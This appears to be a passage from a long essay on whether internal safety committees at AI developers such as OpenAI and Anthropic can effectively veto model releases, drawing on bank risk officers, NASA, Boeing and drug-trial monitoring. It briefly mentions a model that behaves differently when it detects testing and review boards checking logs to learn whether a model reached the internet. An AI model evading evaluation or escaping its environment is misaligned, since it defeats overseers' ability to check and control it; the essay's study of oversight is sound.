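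Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was moving the team's members into its other research groups to better integrate safety work. Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

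Other departures that year fit the idea of two camps less well. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment research and that OpenAI's leaders had supported it. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October, partly to publish more freely. OpenAI disbanded his team as well. David Robinson's later criticism of OpenAI's culture was closer to Leike's.

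The Superalignment team had no veto, so disbanding it removed no formal check, but it may have removed people the formal checks depended on. The SAG and the SSC rely on staff to run tests, notice awkward results and insist that someone look at them.

For example, suppose five employees each have a 30% chance of noticing a hidden flaw and pressing the point. The chance that at least one does is 83%. If three leave and their replacements never challenge the leaders, the chance falls to 51%. The committee has the same power but hears about fewer problems.

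Reviewers who disagree most with the leaders are likely to leave first, so resignations can gradually turn a mixed group into one made up of the leaders' allies. A resignation may alert directors and the public to a dispute, but a reviewer can resign only once and then loses access to the evidence.

It isn't clear that this happened at OpenAI. The company announced the Safety and Security Committee in the same month that it disbanded the Superalignment team, and the committee later asked for two delays. In 2026, OpenAI's safety staff still found enough problems with GPT-6.1 Astra that the company held it back. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, so OpenAI lost their safety work but the public didn't. A record of staff objections before and after the departures would be better evidence than the number of people who left.

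### Staff acting together

Employees who stay can also oppose a plan together. A company can replace one engineer who refuses to work on a training run, but it would struggle to replace a few hundred, so a large enough group would have an informal veto.

Coordinating a refusal is difficult because each person has to know what the others will do. Suppose 100 engineers think a run is too dangerous, but each will refuse to work on it only if at least 30 others do. If nobody knows how the others feel, everyone keeps working. A public letter with enough names on it could change that.

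In July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that had 1,171 signatures in one early version. They warned that automated AI research might increase AI systems' capabilities faster than people could learn to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

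Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved.

The letter is weak evidence of staff opposing management, because many managers signed it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the idea. Altman said that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Meta declined to comment.

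The signatories also didn't ask anyone to stop work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, welcomed the letter but stressed that it asked only for preparations. People could therefore sign without agreeing on whether a slowdown was needed yet. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking. Because the signatories' views differ so much, we can't tell from the list how many would refuse to work on a particular training run.

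The letter may help a company's leaders more than it constrains them. A chief executive who wants to slow down but fears falling behind rivals can point to staff at those rivals who share the concern. A chief executive who wants to keep going at full speed loses little by endorsing a request that the government has to act on.

An informal veto by employees would also have weaknesses that a committee doesn't. Most employees can't see all the test results, they have no agreed procedure for deciding, and many own shares that gain value when a launch succeeds. Employees may also side with the leader against the people meant to check him, as most of OpenAI's staff did after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

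## Have vetoes of this kind worked in other industries?

Experience in other industries suggests that a reviewer's standing and independence matter more than whether the post exists. US banks with powerful risk officers came through the 2008 financial crisis better than others, but banks that appointed one because the law required it don't seem to have become safer. Inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners found that safety staff depended on the people they were checking. In medicine, outside committees can only recommend stopping a drug trial, yet they get companies to stop expensive ones. None of this evidence comes from AI companies, so applying it to them is an inference.

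### Banks with powerful risk officers

A trader can earn bonuses for years from bets that nearly always pay off but occasionally cause a huge loss. Many banks employ a chief risk officer to notice such bets and restrain the people making them. A head of safety at an AI company similarly has to restrain colleagues who gain by going ahead.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether strong risk management makes a difference. They studied 72 US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined the answers to six questions into an index:

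- Does the company have a chief risk officer or an equivalent?
- Is that person an executive officer?
- Is that person among the five best-paid executives?
- How does the officer's pay compare with the chief executive's?
- Does any independent director on the board's risk committee have experience in finance?
- Does that committee meet more often than average?

None of these questions is about whether the officer could refuse a trade, so the index measures how much influence the reviewers have and gives little evidence of whether they hold a veto.

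The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across the sample. Companies with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. One standard deviation in the index is roughly the gap between an average company and one just inside the top sixth. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared different companies, a rise of that size went with a 5.4% reduction in tail risk, from 4.7% to about 4.4%. When they followed the same company over time, the reduction was 13.2%, to about 4.1%.

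The index for 2005 and 2006 also predicted how companies fared in the crisis. In 2007 and 2008, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk, and companies with higher scores had fewer bad loans and higher profits. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that link faded once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

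Outside the crisis, companies with a higher index earned their shareholders no more than others, so a board that judged its risk officer by the share price would have seen no benefit until 2007. An AI company's safety committee could have the same trouble, because investors would notice the delays it caused every year but might never learn that it had prevented a disaster.

### Did the risk officers cause the lower risk?

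A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, which would make the officer seem responsible for the lower risk. Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture, and the link between stronger risk management and lower risk remained. But this comparison doesn't rule out a change in culture, since a bank could become more cautious after a bad year, then strengthen its risk management and cut its risks at the same time.

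To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli used the aftermath of Russia's 1998 financial crisis, when many US banks strengthened their risk management. They predicted each company's later index from how much other companies of similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000, and found a link between the predicted index and tail risk. This is better evidence of causation because one bank's decision to change its risk management can't explain what its peers did.

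The method assumes that the peers' decisions affected a company's later risk only through its own risk management. This is doubtful, since banks of similar size share regulators and lines of business. The prediction was also fairly weak over the longer period, with an F-statistic of 9.2, below the minimum of 10 that statisticians often want. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations matter in practice, and claim only that changing attitudes to risk can't account for the whole result.

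The study also didn't establish which part of the index accounted for the results. Higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with a powerful risk officer, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee. Neither the officer nor the committee had a clear effect alone in comparisons of the same companies over time.

The banks that did worst in 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade and didn't strengthen it more than others did. This loosely fits Gratton and Morelli's prediction that incompetent politicians will resist a veto when bad results are slow to appear. But companies whose chief executives gained more from a volatile share price had stronger risk management, so some boards evidently added controls where the temptation to take risks was greatest.

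The study has only weak evidence about selection. Companies with a higher index were more likely to have changed their chief executive in the previous year. New leaders may have brought in stronger controls, or boards willing to replace a chief executive may also have wanted a strong risk officer. Neither explanation would mean that risk officers helped boards find better leaders.

### Reporting to the board instead of the chief executive

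The index doesn't record whom the risk officer answers to. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined this in 85 US banks, whose shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, it found that share returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither reporting line.

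The differences are enormous, but the officer reported to the board at only seven banks and to the chief executive at only six, so one or two unusual banks could have produced much of the result. Better-run banks may also have chosen to have the officer report to the board, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no statistical method for ruling out this kind of problem.

Their results for risk committees suggest that how active a committee is matters more than whether it exists. Having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting per year with returns about 5 points higher. On these figures, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did better than one with no committee, and the average was about four.

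Banks with more independent directors did no better in the financial crisis, and in some comparisons they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks into risks that shareholders wanted at the time. A director can be independent of the chief executive and still favour a dangerous plan if she answers to investors who favour it. OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding on safety, which addresses this problem, at least on paper.

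### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used the law as a natural experiment, with data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

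Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. If share prices had become 20% less volatile in both groups, for example, the new committees and officers would have added nothing, because banks that already had them would have improved just as much. They also compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it that had not complied voluntarily.

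Neither comparison showed that a committee or an officer reduced risk. The first gave weak evidence that risk officers increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but apparently for other reasons.

This is better causal evidence than the earlier studies, since Congress decided which banks needed a risk officer. But it doesn't directly contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, because they measured how strong the risk function was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether it existed. A bank that appoints an officer only to satisfy the law may give her little power. There was also no crisis in the years after the law, and the benefits of strong risk management seem to be largest in a crisis.

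*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin, 2017) reported a more worrying pattern, in which banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives soared after many banks appointed chief risk officers. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The paper argues that risk officers wanted to maximise profit for a given level of risk and saw derivatives as a way to do it. In a summary from the American Sociological Association, Pernell said that officers began to treat the safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money and used derivatives to bring risk up to the permitted limit. She added that other managers may have become less cautious, which resembles the rescue effect in Fox and Stephenson's model.

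Banks also use derivatives to protect themselves, so larger holdings don't necessarily cause more harm. Banks may also have hired risk officers because they already planned to expand in derivatives. Still, the proposed mechanism could apply at an AI company. A head of safety rewarded for the number of launches she made possible might become skilled at getting each model just under the threshold.

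The board's own work may matter too. *Risk governance*, another study of US bank holding companies, found that performance improved significantly at those whose boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept. This is again an association, and these boards may differ from others in many ways.

Banks are a useful comparison because their risk officers also work inside companies that profit from taking risks. But a bank's losses show up in its accounts and share price, while much of the harm from an AI model could fall on outsiders.

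### NASA's dependent safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but NASA never obtained them.

In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the accident on NASA's organisation as well as the foam that hit the shuttle. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but didn't challenge the managers' conclusion that it was harmless. They depended on the shuttle programme for money and couldn't do detailed analyses of their own. Worried engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. OpenAI's staff faced a similar burden of proof before the Hugging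 Face break-in.

NASA had also come to accept the danger of foam coming off and hitting the shuttle, which the shuttle's original requirements did not allow. This happened on flight after flight without disaster, so managers began to treat it as a maintenance problem. No single launch decision looked like a major relaxation of the rules.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements, have the sole power to grant exceptions to them, and verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Programme managers could then neither waive a requirement nor cut the authority's budget.

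NASA first gave this authority to the chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. The Return to Flight Task Group, a panel of outside experts, accepted NASA's plan in 2005, although it had hardly been tested. NASA later divided the authority between engineering, safety and medical staff and gave its field centres a larger role.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched in July and returned safely.

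On that occasion, the two officials could advise against the launch but not veto it. Their objection was still far more visible than the engineers' worries in 2003, and Griffin had to accept responsibility for rejecting it. The safe landing doesn't prove him right, since even a launch with a one-in-ten chance of disaster would usually succeed.

The shuttle's later record can't show whether the reforms worked either. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights by the time of the accident, and then flew 22 more without losing another. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 67%. NASA also redesigned parts of the tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so any improvement might have come from those changes.

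The investigators' account is strong evidence about how reviewers fail when they lack independence, but it describes one organisation and has no comparison group. NASA also had detailed hardware requirements, which gave reviewers firm standards to enforce. AI developers are still writing their requirements and often change them as their models improve.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

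The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new airliner before airlines can fly it. It doesn't have enough specialists to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays these employees and decides whether to promote them.

This arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused new software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it properly. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some employees who acted for the FAA.

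The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure said in its final report in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

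In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator.

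The FAA had a veto and was independent of Boeing's management, but it still approved the aircraft, partly because the people who supplied its evidence worked for Boeing. OpenAI's SSC is less independent of the company than the FAA was of Boeing, and it also depends on employees for evidence. If those employees fear for their careers, they may withhold that evidence, and the SSC may never use even a strong veto.

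Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. Among other changes, it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf. In 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere. However, the panel thought managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

The inquiries reconstructed how the approval went wrong, but they didn't establish that delegation makes aircraft less safe in general. The FAA has long relied on company employees to help certify aircraft, and commercial flying in the United States has an excellent safety record. A fair test would compare similar projects with more and less delegation, including projects whose aircraft never had an accident.

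Aviation regulators could also withdraw a product already in use, a backstop that AI mostly lacks. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. A government might be able to order an AI company to take a model off its own servers, but it couldn't recall published weights.

### How committees stop drug trials

A large drug trial often has a data monitoring committee, usually a few doctors and at least one statistician who have no stake in the result. In many trials, neither the patients nor the company running the trial knows who is receiving the drug, but the committee can see results for each group during the trial. It might recommend stopping because the drug is causing harm, clearly works, or is unlikely to show a benefit.

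The company usually makes the final decision, so the committee can advise but not veto. In practice, the company would find it hard to ignore the committee's advice. Ethics committees can suspend a trial, and the US Food and Drug Administration can order a company to halt one. Doctors might also refuse to keep giving patients a drug that independent experts considered dangerous.

Pfizer had spent about $800 million developing torcetrapib, a drug it hoped would prevent heart attacks by raising "good" cholesterol. In December 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of about 15,000 patients saw that 82 people taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer ended it and abandoned the drug.

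The committee had influence partly because it had evidence that the company did not. At an AI developer, staff usually see the results first. An adviser who controls the crucial evidence may have more influence than a veto body that sees only a summary.

Monitoring committees also have to avoid acting on chance results. If a committee checks a trial five times and applies the usual 5% significance threshold each time, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of appearing to have an effect at least once. Many trials therefore set a much stricter threshold for early checks. Under one common rule with five checks, the first check requires a result that chance alone would produce about five times in a million. By the last check, the threshold is about 4%.

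Even so, trials that stop early because a treatment seems to work tend to exaggerate the benefit. A 2005 review of 143 such trials by Victor Montori and colleagues found that they had recruited an average of 63% of their planned patients. In 2010, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 similar trials that had not. The estimated risk ratio (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) was 29% lower in the trials that stopped early. If completed trials showed a treatment cutting the risk of death by 20%, those that stopped early would typically show a cut of about 43%.

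Some statisticians think this comparison overstates the problem. Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn argued in 2009 that a well-designed stopping rule causes little exaggeration once a trial has collected at least half of its planned data.

These findings are more relevant to wrongly releasing a model than to wrongly blocking one. When a committee stops a trial because the drug seems to work, the nearest equivalent at an AI company would be cutting a safety evaluation short because the first results look reassuring. Stopping a trial because the drug seems harmful is closer to a veto. In that case the committee faces the problem in Gratton and Morelli's model, because nobody collects the later results that might have shown the drug was safe.

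Drug trials provide much weaker evidence about the committees than about the drugs, because researchers randomly assign patients to groups but nobody randomly assigns which trials have a committee. Companies often follow a committee's advice to stop a trial, but we don't know how many would have stopped anyway.

### How do AI developers differ?

| Field | Can reviewers measure failure? | Who outside can stop the work? | Do the professionals need a licence? | How fast is the competition? |
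|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Yes for ordinary losses; crises are rare | Bank supervisors | Not usually for risk officers | Fast in trading, slower in lending |
| Space shuttle | Poorly, because there were only 135 flights | No separate safety regulator | Not usually for NASA's engineers | Little direct competition, but strong pressure over schedules |
| Airliners | Yes, over millions of flights; poorly for a new design | The FAA and foreign regulators | Yes for pilots; the FAA authorises those who certify for it | A new model takes years |
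| Drug trials | Yes, by comparing groups of patients | Medicines regulators and ethics committees | Yes for doctors | A trial often takes years |
| AI developers | Partly; there is no agreed rate for severe harm | Some governments, with powers that vary from place to place | No | Developers release new models every few months |

The lack of a strong regulator makes an internal veto more valuable, because there may be nobody else to stop a dangerous model, but it also makes the veto easier to ignore. A drug company that rejects its committee's advice may have to explain itself to a regulator that can halt the trial, while an AI company may only have to explain itself to its own board.

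In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed a stronger arrangement for a possible US government project to build very powerful AI. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse important decisions, including whether to train a new model. But she described the science of evaluating AI models as "still nascent", so even that board might struggle to tell a dangerous plan from a safe one. The bank studies suggest that legal authority alone wouldn't fix this.

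Fast competition leaves less time to gather evidence. A monitoring committee may follow patients for years, whereas OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra within weeks. If a rival is about to launch, an AI developer may also lose much more from a two-month delay than a drug company would.

AI reviewers have one advantage over NASA's safety staff, who could not launch the same shuttle a thousand times to see how often it failed. An AI company can run the same model through thousands of tests and count how often it lies, breaks rules or helps with a forbidden request. This works well for common failures, but it is much less reassuring for a rare disaster or for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

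## What keeps a veto body independent?

A veto body loses its independence when the people it checks control something it needs. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money, and the FAA depended on Boeing's employees for evidence. A safety committee at an AI company could depend on the chief executive for money, evidence and its members' seats. Most proposed remedies would give the board of directors control of these, which helps only if the board is independent too.

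### Caputo's argument from government agencies

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) traces how a warning would move through OpenAI. The Preparedness Team tests a model and reports to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which decides whether to take the case to the company's leaders and the board. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, chose the SAG's members after consulting the board, so the board got its evidence about his plans from people he had picked.

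Suppose the team finds eight serious flaws in a year and a compliant SAG plays down five of them. The board hears about only three, so it can't use its veto on the other five, however strong that veto is.

Some US government agencies face similar pressure from the president. A president who controlled the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, could use it to boost the economy before every election, even if this caused damage later. Several rules protect the bank from this. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for cause, and its funding comes from interest on the government securities it owns, so it doesn't depend on Congress for money.

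Caputo wanted OpenAI to copy these protections. The board would ratify appointments to the SAG and the Preparedness Team. Members would be protected from dismissal and would report directly to the board. A separate fund that didn't depend on the company's growth would pay for their work, so that nobody risked their livelihood by standing up to Altman.

He conceded that this would slow decisions down and take money and effort away from delivering AI's benefits. He also acknowledged that US courts had been turning against independent agencies for much the same reasons, at least since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. He answered that a government is supposed to serve the public as a whole, while an AI company also pursues profit, so there is more reason to shield the people who look after the public's interest. Even then, he thought outside regulation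 would be necessary.

The analogy to the Federal Reserve is weaker in one respect, because a company can usually withdraw the protections it gives its safety staff. Congress wrote the Federal Reserve's protections into law, and a president can't repeal them alone. The proposal would also leave the SAG as an adviser, though the board would be more likely to hear its advice.

### Appointment, removal and pay

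*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses many of the same choices. It defines an ethics board as any group that exists to promote ethical behaviour at a company, whether its members are employees or outsiders under contract.

A chief executive who appoints the reviewers can choose people who will agree. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the company's directors, or a special formation committee, should pick the ethics board's first members, and that the ethics board should choose its own members after that. Otherwise the company could gradually change the ethics board's direction through new appointments. But a badly chosen ethics board would keep choosing people like its existing members. Objections to the first members can also end the project. Google closed an outside AI council in 2019, one week after announcing it, because of protests over two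 members.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving seats to the people most at risk. On a body that reviews surveillance technology, for example, civil rights advocates and members of the communities under surveillance would have as much power as the technical experts. This would give outside stakeholders a vote, which none of the AI developers' committees does. The proposal is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which could put almost anyone at risk.

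Reviewers also lose their independence if the leader can dismiss them. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for a decision the member made. One-year terms like the SAG's can defeat this protection, because the leader can decline to reappoint a critic. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, serve a three-year term and can serve two more.

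A company can also influence a board less visibly, through its funding. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting. With two official meetings a year, each member received $15,000, probably too little to buy anyone's loyalty but also too little to pay for much of their time. Meta's board had an annual budget of $20 million, and Meta put several years' money into a trust in advance. Meta therefore couldn't punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the next month's funds, though it could still decide not to refill the trust.

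OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) has a stronger rule on resources. The company must give the nonprofit the staff, research and models that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC could therefore get its own technical staff without Altman's consent if the rest of the nonprofit's board supported it.

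### Evidence and the right to publish

A company can mislead its reviewers without lying. Schuett and colleagues point out that it can send information late or hide the important part in a very long document. They advise reviewers to combine several sources and cross-check anything important. For instance, reviewers could get to know a few trusted employees, talk to internal auditors, or offer whistleblowers a safe person to contact. But a whistleblower's account may be too negative, just as a manager's may be too positive.

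The board that Stix and colleagues propose for internal deployment would have better access. It would decide whether staff could use a new model and, if so, who could use it and for what. A team of employees would test the model and write the board's main report, so the board would face the same problem that Caputo identified at OpenAI. But the board could also check system logs and live usage data, audit who had access, and order an outside assessment. It might learn from a log that a model had reached the internet, even if nobody on the team mentioned it.

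A veto body needs staff to read a developer's logs, as well as access to them. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Part-time directors without staff would do a worse job of reviewing the logs, even with unlimited access.

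Reviewers who can't publish depend on the company to tell others that they objected. Schuett and colleagues think publicity can give even a non-binding decision some force, because it may cause a public outcry. Axon's ethics board published two annual reports. But Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned in public. The resignations drew attention to the plan and effectively ended the board.

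Some of what a safety committee learns would be dangerous to publish, such as how a model gets around a particular safeguard. Stix and colleagues would let the review board they propose, rather than the company, decide what to share with cleared staff and government agencies.

### What happens if the committee doesn't act?

When a committee lacks the votes to act, the default decides the outcome. For example, a committee of five that needs three votes to act might split two to two over a launch, with one member absent. The launch then goes ahead if the committee can only block it, but waits if it needs the committee's approval.

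Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too large a majority or quorum can bias a board towards inaction. A board's timetable can have the same effect. Meta's Oversight Board normally gives eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings and at least two days' notice of remote ones, except in emergencies. An AI company can train, test and launch an updated model in little more than eight weeks. A board that can meet only at the company's request is even more constrained, because the company can prevent a meeting by not requesting one.

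OpenAI's agreement with California promises the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an approval right, so work shouldn't go ahead if the committee doesn't respond. But when Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) examined the SSC's powers, OpenAI hadn't published the document that sets them out, which the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how many votes the committee needed or how long it had to decide.

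Under a sign-off rule, reviewers could hold up a good model indefinitely by never voting. One compromise would be a deadline after which the decision passed to the nonprofit's full board. If the launch instead went ahead automatically at the deadline, management could avoid a veto by sending the evidence late.

### Who can overrule a refusal?

An ethics board made up of employees can rarely bind the company, and senior managers can disband it. Schuett and colleagues think an outside board can do better by signing a contract that makes its decisions binding, but the board still can't physically stop a launch. A company that broke the contract would owe damages, but if it expected to earn $500 million from the launch, it might be willing to pay $50 million.

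One proposal would let the company's directors override a refusal only if they reach the same majority as the ethics board did. If four out of five board members refused, for example, at least 80% of the directors would have to vote to go ahead. This seems sensible because it makes a divided ethics board easier to overrule than a united one. The people who proposed it doubted that many companies would accept an ethics board with binding powers at all. In 2023, the only one they knew of was Meta's, which ruled on posts, not on AI models.

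Sahoo and colleagues would also limit vetoes by tying them to thresholds the institution writes down in advance. Their proposal concerns military uses of AI research, so applying it to a company's releases is an inference. A committee could refuse to hand over research if, for example, it found a credible plan for military use or a likely breach of international law. The people it refused could appeal, and anti-retaliation rules would protect anyone who objected.

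Their argument for a veto is that responsibility gets lost when many people share it. In a simple model, they put the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce at

ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n

where n is the number of people or organisations in the chain and α is the chance that each link coordinates properly. With six in the chain and α at 95%, only about 13% is enforceable. With a binding veto, they set the figure at 100%. But this is an assumption and not a result, so the model can't show that vetoes work. It assumes away appointment, evidence and all the other ways in which a veto body can become weak.

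Their comparison with medical research is more useful. In the United States, researchers need approval from an institutional review board before they experiment on people, and the board can order changes later. Sahoo and colleagues credit these boards with preventing abuses like the Tuskegee study, in which officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. They add that underfunded boards miss harms and that an institution's culture can undermine a board's authority. The boards protect only the people in the study, not anyone harmed by what others do with the findings.

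Written thresholds protect reviewers by making it harder for leaders to call a refusal arbitrary. But at OpenAI the chief executive approves changes to the thresholds, and thresholds also limit what reviewers can refuse. The Safety and Security Committee's broader power under the 2025 agreement avoids that limit. A company could combine thresholds with this broader power by having a threshold trigger a review automatically and leaving reviewers free to refuse for other reasons.

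### OpenAI's nonprofit owner

The agreements of October 2025 are meant to secure the SSC's independence through ownership. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so the company's managers can't abolish it. The Foundation must also tell the California Attorney General in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

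The SSC's chair, Kolter, cannot be a director of the company. He can attend all meetings of its board and the board's committees, and he receives everything the directors receive, including any additional information on safety and security. This is a reasonable way to give him evidence without making him share the directors' responsibility for the company's business. But he still hears mostly what management chooses to tell the directors.

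The weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. Fortune (2025) reported that the other three members of the SSC also sat on the company's board. They could hear Altman's case for a launch as company directors and then review that launch as members of the nonprofit's committee. Altman is also a director of the Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, so he may have a say in who joins the committee unless he stands aside.

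Paul Christiano's arrival makes the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) somewhat more independent of the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has confirmed that he is joining its own board and the SSC, and that he will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. If the other SSC members stay, two of the five will have no seat on the company's board, which is too few to outvote the three who do. Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US government's centre for testing AI models, and will take no part in any of its OpenAI-related matters or model evaluations. That addresses one conflict of interest but deprives the government of some of his expertise.

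The agreements try to keep the other directors honest by imposing duties on them. Those who sit on both boards must put the mission first on safety and take yearly training about whom they serve. The company's compliance chief and outside lawyers provide the training. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board judges whether they are. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that even conscientious directors would struggle to keep the two roles separate.

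Shareholders can also remove a company director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation had 26% of the shares in October 2025. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of the remaining votes to remove a director the Foundation supported. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, the others would need about 78%. Since only the Foundation can appoint a replacement, this power is more useful for threatening directors than for taking control.

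The Foundation's stake in the company may be the bigger problem. It was worth about $130 billion, and the Foundation will get more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this would bias the SSC towards fast releases. Members can't keep the money themselves, but they might reasonably think of the medical research it could fund.

Outsiders can enforce these arrangements to some extent. A court in San Francisco can settle disputes over the California agreement, which ends only if both sides consent in writing. Delaware News explained that under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. In principle, an attorney general could go to court if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. Not For Private Gain called for the committee to record its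 reasons when it made each important decision, since a case would be hard to prove without that record.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, which avoids the Foundation's problem. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it gave the trustees a special class of shares with the power to elect and remove some of its directors. The portion of the board they could elect was to grow in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, until it became a majority.

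Trustees serve one-year terms, like members of OpenAI's SAG, but the other trustees decide who stays and who joins, so Amodei can't remove a critic by waiting for her term to end. The Trust's influence over a particular launch is mostly indirect. It can choose directors who take safety seriously, but once elected they also owe duties to the company and depend on management for much of their information.

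A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic, which called the Trust an experiment, included this provision as a failsafe. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. The provision protects the company against trustees who behave badly, but nearly unanimous investors could also use it to weaken the Trust for being too cautious.

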